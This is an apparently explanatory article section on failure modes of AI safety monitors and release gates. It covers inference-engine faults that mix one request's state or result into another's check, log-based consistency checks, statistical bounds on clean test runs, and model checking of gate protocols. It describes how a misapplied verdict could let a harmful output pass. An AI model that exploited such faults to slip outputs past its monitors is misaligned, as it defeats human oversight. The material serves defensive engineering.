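For the corrupted state, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen3-8B, arithmetic problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the fault. One problem asked for the total of 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model answered 87 in all ten trials when the problem ran alone, and 63 in all ten trials alongside the trigger. The wrong answer was fluent but left out the first 24 outfits.

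#### What contamination would do to a monitor

GRIEF did not test safety monitors, but a monitor that shares an engine with other models or other customers' requests would be exposed to the same faults. If the engine mixed another request's saved state into a check, the monitor could return "allow" for a harmful output, and the gate would accept it, as with the hash collisions described earlier. The slowdown would make the monitor miss its time limit, and a gate that fails closed would then block nearly everything.

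The evidence for contamination in the arithmetic test is disputed. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the catalogue entry that Zhao and colleagues cite for it, was updated in August and includes another explanation. Requests that arrive at different times can form batches of different shapes, and rounding can then change the answers. According to the entry, a proposed patch did not fix the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed the fault as disputed in October.

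One of Zhao and colleagues' results fits both explanations. When they replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text, the wrong answers were identical. They concluded that the trigger disturbs the engine's state without passing on its words. But if the replacement texts produced batches of the same shape, rounding could also have given the same answers. On the other hand, the answers stayed correct beside an ordinary request, and GRIEF's confirmation step is meant to remove near-ties. Repeating the experiment with vLLM's batch-invariant setting, which is meant to stop the batch from affecting the results, would help settle the question.

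That setting did not help when a user tried it on another vLLM fault. In pull request 39591, *Zero block_table row tail to fix concurrent variable-length prefill non-determinism*, parasol-aser traced the fault. When a short request took over a long request's batch row, the end of the row still listed the old request's cache blocks. The engine could then read blocks that belonged to another active request. The proposed fix clears the rest of the row, but it had not been merged when parasol-aser described it in April 2026.

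NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* describes a more direct mix-up that vLLM fixed in version 0.27.0. When a number became too large for the space reserved for it, one request could receive part or all of another user's result from the same batch. If both requests were safety checks, one output could get the other's verdict. A company can reduce these risks by giving the monitor its own engine, but the monitor's checks would still share batches with one another.

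### Consistency checks in production

Some faults appear only under real traffic, so a company should also search its logs for verdicts and outputs that do not match. Four findings deserve attention:

| Finding | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| A verdict names an output that nobody submitted | an altered identifier, or a reply from before a restart |
| One monitor gives the same output both "allow" and "block" | a retry with a score near the threshold, or another output's verdict |
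| The gate releases an output without every required verdict | a path around the gate, or a monitor that was down |
| The hash of the released output differs from the hash that the monitor judged | an edit after the check, or a verdict from another output |

For these checks, every log entry needs the output's identifier, request, turn, attempt, span, policy version and hash. A verdict entry also needs the monitor's name, its label and an identifier for the verdict. A release entry should list the verdicts the gate relied on and record where the output went. Timestamps are useful for measuring delays, but they cannot reliably show whether a verdict came before a release, because the clocks on two servers may differ by a few milliseconds.

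The following database query finds releases without a matching "allow" from the harm monitor:

```sql
SELECT r.output_id
FROM releases r
LEFT JOIN verdicts v
  ON  v.output_id = r.output_id
  AND v.hash = r.hash
  AND v.monitor = 'harm'
  AND v.label = 'allow'
WHERE v.output_id IS NULL;
```

The monitor must write its own log entries, using the text it received. Suppose the gate applies B's "allow" to A, as in the first example. If the gate writes the only log, it will record "A: allow, released", and nothing will look wrong. If the monitor separately records that it blocked A, the query will find the release. Two separate logs still cannot reveal the error if the monitor hashes the right text but reads the score from another row.

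After the mix-up in March 2023, OpenAI used a program to examine its logs and make sure that messages were available only to the right users. It also compared several data sources to identify the affected users. A company could investigate misapplied verdicts the same way, but only if it had recorded the identifiers and hashes beforehand.

Missing log entries can also indicate a problem. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents that logs each permission decision before a tool starts, and then whether the tool finished, failed or was cancelled. A gate can similarly record whether each output it receives was released, blocked or timed out. An output with no recorded outcome may be stuck or may have left by another route.

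### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a test runs *n* independent trials and finds no misattribution. If the true chance of a failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

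| Trials without a failure | Upper bound | Possible failures in a million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The bound is most useful for checking a fix when the earlier failure rate is known. Before parasol-aser's fix, about 11 in 200 runs (5.5%) gave different answers. If the fix had no effect, the chance of 200 clean runs would be about 1 in 80,000.

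The trials must be independent and resemble real use. Twenty outputs from the same burst of traffic are closer to one trial than to twenty. A test that never cancels a request cannot detect a race condition that requires a cancellation, however many trials it runs.

GE Energy's alarm system had run for more than three million hours without the bug appearing. If each hour counts as an independent trial, that record puts an upper bound of one failure per million hours on the failure rate. More than 100 utilities used the system, and 100 copies together run for 876,000 hours a year, so the record was still consistent with almost one failure a year across those copies. The hours were not independent, though, because the bug needed an unusual combination of alarms. A GE Energy manager told The Register that he was not sure more testing would have found it.

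### Controlling or exploring the order of events

Engineers can force a rare order of events in a test instead of waiting for it to occur. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe deterministic simulation, which runs a whole distributed system inside one program that controls the timing, the order of messages and every other source of randomness. Engineers can then replay an order that once caused a bug or search for others that cause bugs.

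The paired test above is a small simulation of this kind. It sorts the messages before shuffling them because Python may go through the set of monitors in a different order each time the program starts. Without the sort, the same seed could give a different result.

For a very small system, a program can try every order in which the verdicts could arrive. Three verdicts, for outputs A, B and C, can arrive in six orders. If only A is harmful, a gate that matches verdicts to outputs by arrival order gives the right results in the two orders where A's verdict comes first and fails in the other four. But 40 verdicts can arrive in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders, which is too many to try.

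A model checker explores a simplified description of the system. Many orders of events lead to the same state, and the checker needs to examine each state only once. If it finds a state that breaks a rule, it can show the steps that led there. Brooker and Desai report that model checking helped AWS find design errors when it changed how its S3 storage service keeps data consistent.

In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked a protocol with a problem much like a misdirected approval. Some agents type several commands into a terminal in advance. If a program stops to ask a question, it reads the next command as the answer, although the agent has not seen the question. In one test, a database script read a command to change folders as the answer to its question and rebuilt the database.

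Yang and colleagues' protocol holds the queued command until the agent has read the question. They described it in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system changes state, and checked seven properties with the tool TLC. With the protocol's rules, the model violated none of the properties in any of its 499 states, compared with five violated without the rules. They also confirmed that the agent could still answer a running program and that their software could still interrupt one, since a protocol that never delivers a command would be safe but useless. They then tested the rules on real programs, because the software might not follow the model.

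A similar model of a safety gate could have two outputs, two attempts at each and two monitors. Verdicts could be late, repeated or missing, and the policy could change at any step. The checker would look for any state in which the gate releases an output without the verdicts for that output, and would confirm that the gate can still release harmless outputs.

The result depends on what the model includes. Yang and colleagues treated the last check on a waiting program and the signal that interrupts the program as one step, so their model could not reveal a race between the two. *TraceFix* (2026), which applies TLC to groups of agents, notes that the search is complete only within the chosen limits, such as the number of agents and the length of a queue. A gate that works with two outputs in the model could still fail with three, or it could fail because a programmer implemented a step differently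 from the model.

AWS uses a tool called PObserve to check running software against its models. The tool reads structured logs from tests or production and checks whether the recorded events follow an order that the specification allows. For a safety gate, PObserve could use the same log entries as the consistency checks and report any output released after a newer attempt had replaced it, even if every hash matched.
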